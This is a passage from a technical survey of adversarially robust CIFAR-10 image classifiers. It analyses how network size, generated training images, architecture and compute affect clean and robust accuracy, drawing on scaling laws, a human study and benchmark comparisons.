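The table compares networks that Wang and colleagues trained on EDM images, for two network sizes and two amounts of generated data. Its last row and last column give the differences.

| | 1 million images | 50 million images | Gain from 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 91.12 / 63.35 | 92.27 / 67.17 | +1.15 / +3.82 |
| WRN-70-16 | 91.98 / 65.54 | 93.25 / 70.69 | +1.27 / +5.15 |
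| Gain from the larger network | +0.86 / +2.19 | +0.98 / +3.52 | +0.12 / +1.33 |

The bottom right cell is the interaction, the extra gain from changing both at once. For clean accuracy it is 0.12 points. Five repeated runs of the WRN-28-10 varied by ±0.15 points, and an interaction combines the noise of four runs, so 0.12 is indistinguishable from zero. For robust accuracy it is 1.33 points, several times larger than noise would produce. The larger network made better use of the additional images, as Wang and colleagues expected, but the benefit appeared in robust accuracy.

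Clean accuracy rises by 2.13 points from the top left cell to the bottom right one. The larger network accounts for 0.86 to 0.98 points of this, and the move to the column labeled "50 million images" accounts for 1.15 to 1.27. The order in which one changes data and size hardly affects this split because the interaction is so small. Order matters more for robust accuracy, where the larger network adds either 2.19 or 3.52 points depending on which change comes first.

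#### What the second column also changed

The networks in the 50-million-image column also trained for longer than those in the first column, in larger batches with a lower share of original photographs. With 1 million images, both networks trained for 400 epochs in batches of 512. With 50 million, the WRN-28-10 trained for 1,600 epochs in batches of 2,048 and the WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs in batches of 1,024. Counting repeats, the WRN-28-10 therefore processed four times as many images and the WRN-70-16 five times as many.

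When the WRN-28-10 was trained with 50 million images for the original 400 epochs, the additional images raised clean accuracy by only 0.12 points. The other 1.03 points of the 1.15-point gain came with longer training and larger batches. That 1.03 can't be credited to training length alone, because longer training helps much less with fewer images.

The larger network's extra 400 epochs probably don't explain the interaction in robust accuracy. In a separate series with 20 million images, extending the WRN-28-10's training from 1,600 to 2,000 epochs raised its robust accuracy by only 0.08 points. A larger network might gain more from the same extension, but a gain of 1.33 points would be surprising.

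In one other pair, both networks were trained with 5 million images for 800 epochs, although the larger network used smaller batches. The WRN-28-10 had 91.87% clean and 65.53% robust accuracy, and the WRN-70-16 had 92.58% and 67.92%, a gain of 0.71 points in clean accuracy and 2.39 in robust accuracy. Across the three comparisons, clean accuracy was 0.7 to 1.0 points higher for the network with more than seven times as many parameters.

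The two-by-two comparison also starts after the first million generated images, which bring most of the gain in clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues did not train a WRN-70-16 without generated images, so their experiments can't show how much network size matters without them.

#### Other datasets and limits

Wang and colleagues ran the same four combinations on CIFAR-100, and again on CIFAR-10 with a different limit on the attacker. This limit, called ℓ2, caps the overall size of the change to an image (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values) at 128/255, instead of capping the change to each colour value.

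| Setting | Size gain, 1 million images | Size gain, 50 million images | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | +0.86 / +2.19 | +0.98 / +3.52 | +0.12 / +1.33 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | +2.15 / +3.04 | +2.64 / +3.84 | +0.49 / +0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit | +0.71 / +1.18 | +0.38 / +1.23 | −0.33 / +0.05 |

Larger networks gained more clean accuracy from additional generated images in some settings and less in others, so there is no good evidence that size increases this gain. They gained more robust accuracy from the additional images under the 8/255 limit on both datasets, but about the same as smaller networks under the ℓ2 limit. Increasing network size raised clean accuracy much more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes and only a tenth as many training photographs in each.

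#### The same computing budget spent two ways

Larger networks also take more processor time to train. An epoch of the WRN-70-16 took 9.93 minutes on eight A100 processors, nearly six times the processor time of a WRN-28-10 epoch. At those speeds, 400 epochs of the WRN-70-16 take about 530 processor-hours, and 2,400 epochs of the WRN-28-10 take about 550.

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images and a WRN-70-16 with 1 million, using about the same compute. The WRN-28-10 had 0.46 points more clean accuracy and 1.77 points more robust accuracy. The training time for the WRN-70-16 is an estimate, because they timed it with batches of 1,024 but used batches of 512 in this run. A fairer test would also train the larger network with 20 million images, though 400 epochs are too few to use all of them.

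### Where to put the layers

Two networks with the same number of parameters can distribute them differently. A wide residual network has three stages that work on successively smaller versions of the image. The standard design gives every stage the same number of layers and doubles the channels from one stage to the next.

*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that adding parameters does not necessarily improve robustness and that shrinking the last stage can improve it. The last stage holds most of the parameters in a standard design because it has the most channels. The paper's redesigned network, WRN-34-R, has 90.56% clean and 61.56% robust accuracy on the leaderboard. Averaging the weights over training raised these figures by 0.67 and 0.98 points, to 91.23% and 62.54%, without adding parameters. Both versions used external images.

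*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) studied the design of blocks of layers and the division of depth and width among stages, and derived a rule for enlarging a network within a given amount of computation. Its WRN-A4, trained with external images, has 91.58% clean and 65.79% robust accuracy. That is about the same robust accuracy as the much larger WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained with web photographs in 2020, and about half a point more clean accuracy. But the ordinary WRN-70-16 trained with CutMix in 2021 did better on both, so a change of training method can raise clean accuracy at least as much as this design did.

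The best-controlled comparison is between the redesigned WRN-70-16 in *Robust Principles* and the plain one used by Wang and colleagues. Both have about 267 million parameters and trained on 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs in batches of 1,024. The redesign changed the distribution of depth and width, the initial processing of the image, and the structure of the blocks. It raised clean accuracy by 0.02 points, or two test images, and robust accuracy by 0.38 points. The gain in robust accuracy is probably real, since results vary little between repeated runs.

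Changing the activation function is another way to alter a network's design without making it larger. Gowal and colleagues replaced the usual function, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with a smooth one called Swish. This raised clean accuracy by 0.75 points and robust accuracy by 0.60 without web photographs, and by 0.10 and 1.13 with them. Another smooth function, ELU, lowered clean accuracy by 2.98 points without the photographs and by 1.80 with them, so smoothness alone was not enough. Like increases in size, the useful design changes improved robustness more than clean accuracy. The exception was Swish without the photographs, where the gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

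### Vision transformers

All of these networks are convolutional, so each layer combines neighbouring pixels or features. A layer in a vision transformer can instead combine information from every patch of the image. Vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images, so they usually need more training data. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that they could barely be trained from scratch on datasets as small as CIFAR, so its CIFAR-10 tests used networks pretrained on other images.

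Results for transformers soon improved, but not enough to catch up with convolutional networks. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) found that transformers often stayed robust across several kinds of attack, while convolutional networks tended to overfit to particular ones. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) still found that a WRN-28-10 did better than transformers on low-resolution images. The largest CIFAR-10 transformer from that work, XCiT-L12, was trained with external images and has 91.73% clean and 57.58% robust accuracy on the leaderboard. Compared with the WRN-28-10 of Carmon and colleagues, its clean accuracy is 2.04 points higher and its robust accuracy is 1.95 points lower.

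*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reversed this result by using the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released. Its ViT-B/2 is a "base"-size transformer that splits a CIFAR-10 image into 256 patches of 2 by 2 pixels. It has 85 million parameters, about a third as many as a WRN-70-16, and needs 21.85 billion operations per image, compared with 38.81 billion for the WRN-70-16. Both networks trained for 2,000 epochs in batches of 1,024. The transformer reached 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy, 1.10 and 0.62 points higher than the WRN-70-16.

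#### How much of the gain comes from the architecture

The two networks used different settings, and Wu and colleagues report enough results to see the effect of this difference. Every row of the table except the first shows one of their transformers, all trained with the same 50 million images.

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | β | Label smoothing | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
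| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 2,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 93.03% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 5 | 0.4 | 93.39% | 70.98% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 3 | 0.4 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 2 | 0.4 | 95.21% | 71.22% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 3 | 0.4 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 3 | 0.4 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
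| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 3 | 0.4 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

With the same β and label smoothing, the transformer performed about as well as the WRN-70-16 with a third of the parameters. Its clean accuracy was 0.22 points lower and its robust accuracy was 0.38 points higher. When Wu and colleagues lowered β, the transformer's clean accuracy exceeded that of the WRN-70-16.

Lowering β normally reduces robustness, as it did when Wang and colleagues lowered it from 5 to 2 for a WRN-28-10 with a million images. For the transformer, the same change raised clean accuracy by 1.82 points and robust accuracy by 0.24. Wu and colleagues conclude that the best β depends on the architecture. It could also depend on the data, since the transformer had fifty times as many generated images. Training a WRN-70-16 with 50 million images at β = 2 or 3 would distinguish these explanations, but neither group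 reports doing so. Part of the transformer's 1.10-point lead may therefore come from a lower β that would also have helped the older network.

Wu and colleagues did rule out another explanation, their change of training algorithm. They had replaced stochastic gradient descent, the usual algorithm for updating the weights, with one called Lion. When they trained a WRN-28-10 with Lion, its clean accuracy changed from 92.44% to 92.47% and its robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.42%, so Lion alone doesn't make networks much more accurate. But the transformer needed Lion, and reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent. Wu and colleagues also suggest that transformers use the whole object while wide residual networks rely on the centre of the image. Their evidence is heat maps for example images, which is too little to establish a cause.

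#### A design that depends on generated images

Wu and colleagues also trained the ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different proportions of original and generated images. Trained only on the CIFAR-10 photographs, it had 77.16% clean accuracy, about five points less than Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 had at the end of an 800-epoch run without generated images. With 80% generated images it had 94.17%, and with 90% it had 94.40%. Generated images therefore raised the transformer's clean accuracy by about 17 points, far more than any gain that wide residual networks got from them.

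The amount of generated data probably matters as well as its share. A ViT-B/2 that Huang and colleagues trained with 20 million generated images and no alignment was slightly behind a WRN-28-10 with less than half as many parameters. The ViT-B/2 that Wu and colleagues trained with 50 million had 2.14 points more clean accuracy and 4.90 points more robust accuracy than the one trained with 20 million, though the training settings may also have differed. This interaction between data and network is much stronger than the one between data and size in wide residual networks. It also makes it harder to separate the contribution of the architecture from that of the data, because the architecture that now gives the highest clean accuracy would be a poor choice without the generated images.

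#### A larger transformer or a longer run

The ViT-L/2 transformer has 3.6 times as many parameters as ViT-B/2. At 2,000 epochs, its clean accuracy was 0.40 points higher and its robust accuracy 0.86 points higher, but each training step took 3.25 times as long on the same hardware. Training ViT-B/2 for three times as many epochs took slightly less compute than training ViT-L/2, and it raised clean accuracy by 0.57 points and robust accuracy by 1.21. Both runs used the same 50 million images, so the longer one reused each image more often.

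The best result came from training a large network, the ViT-L/2, for 10,000 epochs. It reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy, 2.08 and 1.26 points above the WRN-94-16 that leads RobustBench. Both networks processed 500 million images in training, but the transformer's training set had only a sixth as many different generated images. Based on the reported speeds, this run took about 16 times as much computing time as the 2,000-epoch ViT-B/2, and its clean and robust accuracy were 1.41 and 3.66 points higher.

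## Scaling laws that fit model size and data together

The four-cell comparison by Wang and colleagues covers only two network sizes and two amounts of data. With a few hundred training runs, researchers can fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its parameter count and number of training images. Developers of language models use such laws to decide how to split a computing budget between a larger model and more text. Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the WRN-94-16 at the top of the leaderboard, fitted three versions of a law for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, two of which also include the quality of the generated images.

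### The training runs behind the law

They trained eight wide residual networks, from a WRN-28-4 with 6 million parameters to a WRN-82-16 with 316 million. They generated the training images using EDM with 5, 6, 7, 10 and 20 sampling steps and two newer diffusion-type generators, PFGM++ and DG. FID ranged from 35.54 for five-step EDM to 1.65 for DG. For four of these seven generator settings, they trained each network on sets of 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images. For the other three, the largest set had 30 million.

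The runs used for the fit contained no original photographs, and the network was trained on each generated image about once. The number of unique images therefore roughly equals the total number of images processed, which was not true of any earlier record-setting model. This makes the law simpler, but a run with more images is always a longer run, so the law can't separate the benefit of new images from the benefit of more training. The WRN-28-10 experiments of Wang and colleagues showed that the two differ.

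All the runs used TRADES with a penalty weight of 5, ten attack steps, label smoothing and weight averaging, but Bartoldson and colleagues adjusted the batch size and learning rate to the number of images after a preliminary search for good values. Otherwise, the larger sets might have looked worse because the settings didn't suit them.

### The fitted formula

The simplest version that covers both data and network size is

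$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and $L$ is the loss on attacked test images. The exponent $\beta$ is unrelated to the β of TRADES. The fit gave $A = 6.69$, $\alpha = 0.24$ and $\beta = 0.23$, so doubling the parameters shrinks the network term by about 15%, and doubling the images does the same to the data term. $E'$ is the loss that remains however large the network and the image set become.

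Image quality enters through the floor and the data term:

$$E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}, \qquad B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}$$

Worse images raise the floor and lower $B'$, so adding more images reduces the loss by less. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts the loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than AutoAttack accuracy. The next table applies their constants to four levels of image quality.

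| FID | Floor $E'$ | Data term at 100 million images | Accuracy under PGD if only the floor remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect images) | 0.480 | 0.143 | 89.8% |
| 1.65 | 0.561 | 0.109 | 83.7% |
| 6.79 | 0.667 | 0.080 | 75.8% |
| 14.26 | 0.742 | 0.067 | 70.1% |

The network term is 0.064 for a WRN-70-16, so an infinitely large network could gain only that much over it. Reducing the FID from 6.79 to 1.65 lowers the floor by 0.106. Much of the predicted improvement in robustness therefore comes from image quality, a separate factor from the number of images and the size of the network.

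FID does not capture everything about the images, though. For a fixed network and 100 million images, the formula predicts a gain of about 1.9 points of robust accuracy when FID falls from 3.17 (DDPM) to 1.82 (20-step EDM). When Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 on EDM images instead of DDPM images, robust accuracy rose by about 4.6 points. The formula has no term for class-conditional generation, which Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest was part of the difference.

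#### How well the formula fits

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the main constants from runs on the DG images, and the two FID exponents from three EDM settings. The formula then predicted the loss accurately for PFGM++ and six-step EDM, which they had held out. It fitted poorly when they included the five-step images. They therefore tried a more complex version, in which the quality of the images limits how many of them are useful:

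$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E'$$

As $D$ grows, $B/D$ approaches zero, leaving only the FID part inside the brackets. With the published constants for this version, the two parts are equal at roughly 300,000 images for an FID of 35.54, 30 million for 6.79, and more than a billion for 1.65. These figures are only orders of magnitude because the constants are rounded. They suggest why it can be worth generating hundreds of millions of images with the best generators, while adding images from a poor generator soon stops helping.

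Both versions add the network term to the data term, which implies that more images lower the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. That is doubtful, because in the four-cell comparison, moving to 50 million images raised robust accuracy by 1.33 points more in the larger network than in the smaller one. Bartoldson and colleagues also saw small networks do worse than the formula predicts on large sets of good images. They excluded from the fit every run that combined fewer than 100 million parameters, more than 10 million images and an FID below 10, which removes 12 of the 40 runs on the DG images.

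Putting those runs back barely changed the constants, so omitting them did not distort the fit much, but it does mean the formula is least reliable for small networks with a lot of good data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found a similar limit in networks with mathematically guaranteed robustness. Their gains from additional CIFAR-10 images eventually faded when the network did not grow too, although the lower quality of generated images may be partly responsible.

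### Dividing a computing budget

Training cost depends on the product of network size and images seen. Bartoldson and colleagues measure it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and find

$$\mathrm{FLOPs} \approx 7822 \cdot N \cdot D$$

which was never more than 1% off in their runs. The constant is large for two reasons. A convolutional network applies each parameter at many positions in the image, so one pass through the network takes about 290 operations per parameter. And one step of adversarial training costs as much as 27 passes:

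- The ten attack steps take 20, with a forward and a backward pass each.
- The attack also needs the network's output on the unaltered image, which takes 1.
- Computing the TRADES loss and updating the weights takes 6.

A standard training step costs about three passes, so adversarial training is nine times as expensive per image.

For a fixed budget, a larger network must train on fewer images. The loss is lowest where a 1% increase in parameters would reduce it by as much as a 1% increase in images:

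$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

Solving this together with the compute rule gives

$$N^* \propto \mathrm{FLOPs}^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^* \propto \mathrm{FLOPs}^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are almost equal, both exponents are about 0.5. Someone with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many images.

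Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with a method that assumes no overall formula for the loss. At each level of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss, then measured how network size and the number of images grew with compute. With PFGM++ images, network size grew as compute to the power 0.56 and the number of images as compute to the power 0.43, which is again fairly even. With the five-step EDM images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27. Because these images are poor, the best use of ten times the compute is a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images.

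An even split between model size and data is not a general rule for robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4% lower attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in data with only a 3.2% lower one. But the models also differed in architecture and training method, and the study did not compare adversarial training on CIFAR-10, so it gives little guidance on how to divide a budget there.

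#### One budget, three networks

The WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was the best ordinary wide residual network before 2024. It has 267 million parameters and trained on 100 million images, counting repeats, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A WRN-82-8 has 79 million parameters, so it can train on 267/79 times as many images, or about 340 million, with the same compute. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that a network of about this size would be the best choice for that compute budget, and trained one. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) lists a third network from the same project that also matches the budget.

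| Network | Parameters | Images seen | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 100 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-12 | 178 million | 150 million | 93.04% | 71.41% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |

The smallest network was the most robust, so the earlier budget had gone into too large a model. All three versions of the law support this conclusion. After training, the WRN-82-8 also needs less than a third of the operations to classify an image.

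However, according to the formula, dividing the budget better accounts for only about 0.4 of the 0.90 points of robust accuracy gained in moving from the WRN-70-16 to the WRN-82-8. The rest may have come from the images. The earlier network used EDM images an average of 1.6 times each, while the newer networks mixed images from EDM, PFGM++ and DG and used most of them only once. The two newer networks differ by only 0.18 points of robust accuracy, hardly more than the variation between identical runs.

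Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss, which works out to about 2.2 times as many images. The smaller network may be the better choice for anyone who must run the classifier many times. The WRN-82-8 falls within the range of small networks and large image sets that they left out when fitting the formula, so its success is a fairly demanding test of that formula.

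#### The largest runs

The WRN-94-16 has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. Training it took about seven times the compute of the networks in the table. EDM, PFGM++ and DG each supplied a third of its 300 million unique generated images. One in eight training images was an original photograph, so each of the 50,000 originals appeared about 1,250 times. The network reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

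The formula gives a gain of 2.9 points of robust accuracy from the 2023 WRN-70-16 to this network, close to the measured 3.02. It attributes 2.5 of those points to the fivefold increase in images seen and less than 0.4 to network size, as expected given that the network grew by only 37%. The newest record therefore comes more from data, or from the longer training that came with it, than from size.

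Another run used 300 million generated images and no original photographs. It reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy, slightly better on both than the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, which trained on real photographs in every batch. With enough good generated images, the classifier doesn't need to train on the photographs directly, although the generators still learned from them.

### Why there is no law for clean accuracy

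The loss in the formula is the TRADES loss on the test images, which combines performance on unaltered and attacked images. A network can lower it by classifying unaltered images better or by becoming more stable under attack, and the fitted constants don't show which it did. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a conversion from loss to accuracy under attack but none to clean accuracy, so their exponents don't show how data and model size affect the clean-accuracy cost.

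The trained models are the only evidence on clean accuracy. At the same compute, the three networks in the table have clean accuracies within 0.21 points of each other, about the spread that repeated runs of one network would produce, although the largest has more than three times as many parameters as the smallest. A smaller network therefore seems able to make up for its size by seeing more images, as it can for robust accuracy. Using seven times the compute, for both larger networks and more images, raised clean accuracy by only 0.43 to 0.64 points, while robust accuracy rose by 2.1 to 3.0 points.

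This could mean that clean accuracy is close to its limit at around 94%. The limit would apply only to wide residual networks with a TRADES weight of 5, because Wu and colleagues' largest transformer reached 95.76% with a weight of 3 and the same number of images seen. A lower weight would probably have raised the newer networks' clean accuracy too, while reducing their robustness. All the runs behind the law used a weight of 5, so they don't show how this trade-off changes with network size and the amount of data. Fitting a law for clean accuracy would require varying the weight along with size and data.

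### The predicted ceiling near 90%

With perfect images, an infinitely large network and unlimited data, the loss in the simpler formula falls to 0.48, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack. The more complex formula has a minimum loss of 0.52, or about 87% accuracy. With images no better than those from DG, the simpler formula gives a ceiling of about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with perfect images, a network would need about 10³⁰ FLOPs to match human performance, which would occupy 25,000 top processors for roughly 3,000 years.

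The ceiling is a long extrapolation from runs that reached at most 74%, and it depends on the choice of formula. The method that follows the best run at each level of compute has no floor on the loss. For PFGM++ images, it gives a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, below the floors of 0.55 and 0.56 in the other two versions. The measured runs don't show which version is right.

#### The human study

To test whether there is a real limit, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that the WRN-94-16 got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and marked their confidence as low or high, and the people then classified the originals. On average, the people named the original class for about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would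 be 90.46%, almost the same as the ceiling with perfect images.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people who classified it were right, or if one was right with high confidence. 727 images were invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed their labeled class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one attacked photograph of a horse looked like another animal. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and people's is an estimated 96.46%.

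The study is good evidence that the attack sometimes changes what a person sees. The 90% figure is much weaker:

- All three people belonged to the research team, so they knew CIFAR-10 and may have known what to expect.
- They did not classify the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. The estimate assumes a perfect score on them.
- The network had misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack. People also made mistakes on the unaltered versions, and these account for roughly a third of their errors on the attacked ones.
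- Only images that the network got wrong could be declared invalid. Removing some of its errors and none of its correct answers was bound to raise its score.

The number of invalid images also depends on the network under attack, because attacks on more robust networks tend to produce changes that people can see. A human limit measured on the WRN-94-16 would probably differ for another network. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) shows the same effect on CIFAR-100 with a different kind of classifier. In one example, a house comes to look like a road within the 8/255 perturbation limit.

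*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) estimated the limit without training any networks. A geometric argument, based on how far a set of misclassified images must spread when an attacker can change every image slightly, gave a limit as high as 90% on CIFAR-10. Accounting for people's uncertainty about the labels gave a lower limit, which the paper argues is more accurate. The match with the other two figures of 90% may therefore be a coincidence.

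Invalid images might also lower clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues show a test image of a horse that the ten-step attack used in training turned into something between a horse and a dog. If the attack does the same to training images, adversarial training penalizes the network for changing its answer on them, even though a person might change theirs too. This could make the network worse at telling real horses from real dogs, but they give only one example and did not measure how common such images are or the effect of removing them.

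### What compute buys when the images stay the same

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about scaling. They trained 320 models of four sizes, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, and varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps from 1 to 10, and the length of training. Some runs added a million DDPM images. They divided the range of compute into 19 intervals, took the most robust model in each, and fitted

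$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \cdot \mathrm{FLOPs}^{0.01}$$

The exponent is so small that ten times the compute raises robust accuracy only from 60% to about 61.4%. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to compute.

Stalder and colleagues fitted a line to the published results of Wang and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues and one other group. Their line rises by about 4.2 points of robust accuracy for every tenfold increase in compute, three times as fast as Debenedetti and colleagues found. The difference probably arises because Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million generated images, so extra compute went into stronger attacks, larger networks and more passes over the same images. The other studies also increased the number of images. Early signs of this pattern appear in Debenedetti and colleagues' own results, where models trained with generated images improved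 faster with compute than those trained without them.

They also trained a small statistical model to predict robust accuracy from the training settings. The most useful predictors were whether a run used generated images, which loss it used, and how many parameters the network had. With generated images, the loss and weight averaging mattered less, and network size mattered more. This agrees with the four-cell comparison, where size mattered more when the network had more images. Like the law of Bartoldson and colleagues, the analysis covers only accuracy under attack.

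#### Results that other laboratories could not reproduce

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt the 2021 recipe of Gowal and colleagues for a WRN-70-16 with a million DDPM images. They got 59.92% robust accuracy, against the 63.58% they cite from the original paper. They checked the code, architecture and settings but could not explain the gap. They concluded that some of the best methods depend on small details of the training setup.

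Stalder and colleagues had similar trouble in 2026, although they started from Wang and colleagues' published code and images. Their WRN-28-10, trained with 20 million images for 2,400 epochs, reached 90.12% clean and 64.40% robust accuracy, 2.32 and 2.91 points below the published model. The gap in clean accuracy is more than twice the gain Wang and colleagues got from a sevenfold increase in network size. A scaling law fitted within one laboratory avoids this problem, but its constants may not hold in another.

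Neither law includes a term for the training method, which can shift the whole scaling curve. Huang and colleagues raised both clean and robust accuracy with the same generated images by aligning the classifier's features with a diffusion model's. Stalder and colleagues added random noise to each image and then smoothed it with an edge-preserving filter, during both training and testing. Their WRN-82-12 reached 74.32% under AutoAttack and 73.00% under a version of the attack that accounts for the randomness. It was trained on a third as many images as the 150-million-image network of the same design, and its clean accuracy was 90.12%, 2.92 points below that network's. Stalder and colleagues attribute most of that loss to the smaller image set and to small differences in training.

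## How far robust models still are from standard accuracy

In VanillaBench, released in July 2026, Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with several normally trained reference models. The standard accuracies came from the results site Papers with Code, two public code collections, and the papers that introduced each architecture. Bunzel trained no new models, so the benchmark's reliability depends on those published scores.

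| Normally trained reference | Its clean accuracy | Mean gap | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best listed model | 99.50% | 12.01 | 4.27 |
| Median of the ten best | 99.28% | 11.79 | 4.05 |
| Median of all listed models | 98.90% | 11.41 | 3.67 |
| Same or related architecture (96 models) | 96.00% (median) | 7.59 | 0.11 |
| Exactly the same architecture (41 models) | 96.00% (median) | 7.92 | 2.18 |

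The three references from the public list hardly differ, because nearly all of its 20 or so CIFAR-10 entries are close to 99%. The larger difference is between those models and standard versions of the architectures that robustness researchers use. About a third of the 12-point gap therefore comes from comparing older convolutional networks with the best image classifiers of any kind, and adversarial training accounts for the remaining 7.6 points.

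These averages cover seven years of research, including its failures. The largest gap, 54.77 points, is for a five-layer network with 44.73% clean accuracy that was designed to be provably robust. The smallest gap to a standard model with exactly the same architecture, 2.18 points, is for a ResNet-18 with only 1.35% robust accuracy. Three other models in the average have robust accuracies below 0.3%.

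The ten most robust models in Bunzel's ranking, which uses AutoAttack accuracy, average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best standard model. The ten include one model whose robust accuracy a later attack lowered from 71.28% to 64.20%, and two that each pair a robust network with a standard one. If models are instead ranked by the lowest robust accuracy that RobustBench lists for each, and the two pairs are left out of the top ten, the remaining eight average 93.09%, 6.41 points below the best standard model.

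### Why averages by year are a poor trend line

Bunzel also averages the clean accuracy of the robust models by year of publication. The mean was 87.14% in 2018, 84.56% in 2020, 88.39% in 2021, 87.50% in 2022, 93.16% in 2023 and 91.42% in 2024. The drop from 2023 to 2024 does not mean that adversarial training got worse.

The yearly figures differ mostly because researchers submitted different kinds of experiments. The 2018 figure comes from a single model. The 2020 figure is the mean of 25 models, and the five-layer network alone lowers it by 1.66 points. The 2023 figure is the mean of four models, all trained on at least 10 million generated images. The 2024 figure is the mean of ten models. Three of them used no extra images and have clean accuracies between 85.31% and 86.54%, and two are the pairs of networks, with over 95%. Without those five, the 2024 mean is 93.16%, the same as in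 2023.

Bunzel's year-matched reference, the best standard model published up to a given year, has a similar weakness in its early years. For 2018 it is 93.57%, although Zagoruyko and Komodakis had reported 96.00% for a WRN-28-10 in 2016. Bunzel notes that the public lists have been trimmed, which probably explains the omission. With this reference, the mean gap nearly doubles from 6.43 points in 2018 to 12.38 in 2019 because a much better standard model enters the list, while the mean clean accuracy of the robust models changes by only 0.15 points.

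### One robust model against three references

The WRN-28-10 that Wang and colleagues trained on 20 million generated images is useful for comparison because two standard accuracy scores exist for the same architecture. Its clean accuracy is 92.44%, meaning it misclassifies 756 of the 10,000 unaltered test images, and its robust accuracy is 67.31%. The last column of the table compares its loss of clean accuracy with that of the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues, measured against the same reference.

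| Normally trained reference | Clean accuracy | Test images it gets wrong | Cost of the robust WRN-28-10 | Share of the 2018 cost removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 522 | 2.34 | 69% |
| Zagoruyko and Komodakis's WRN-28-10 | 96.00% | 400 | 3.56 | 60% |
| Best listed model | 99.50% | 50 | 7.06 | 43% |

The robust network's clean accuracy is now only slightly below that of RobustBench's own standard model, and by that comparison more than two thirds of the 2018 gap has closed. But the same network makes fifteen times as many mistakes as the best listed model, and measured against that model, most of the 2018 gap remains.

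Someone choosing a classifier for a product could use the 99.50% model, so they would give up 7.06 points of clean accuracy by choosing the robust WRN-28-10, which scores 92.44%. The effect of adversarial training itself is closer to 3.56 points, the gap to the 96% that other researchers have reached with the same architecture and ordinary training. Comparing against the 94.78% reference makes the gap look too small, because the robust network had a long, carefully tuned run. The two standard WRN-28-10 scores differ by 1.22 points, more than the 0.81 points of clean accuracy between the best WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues.

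### A borrowed score for the larger network

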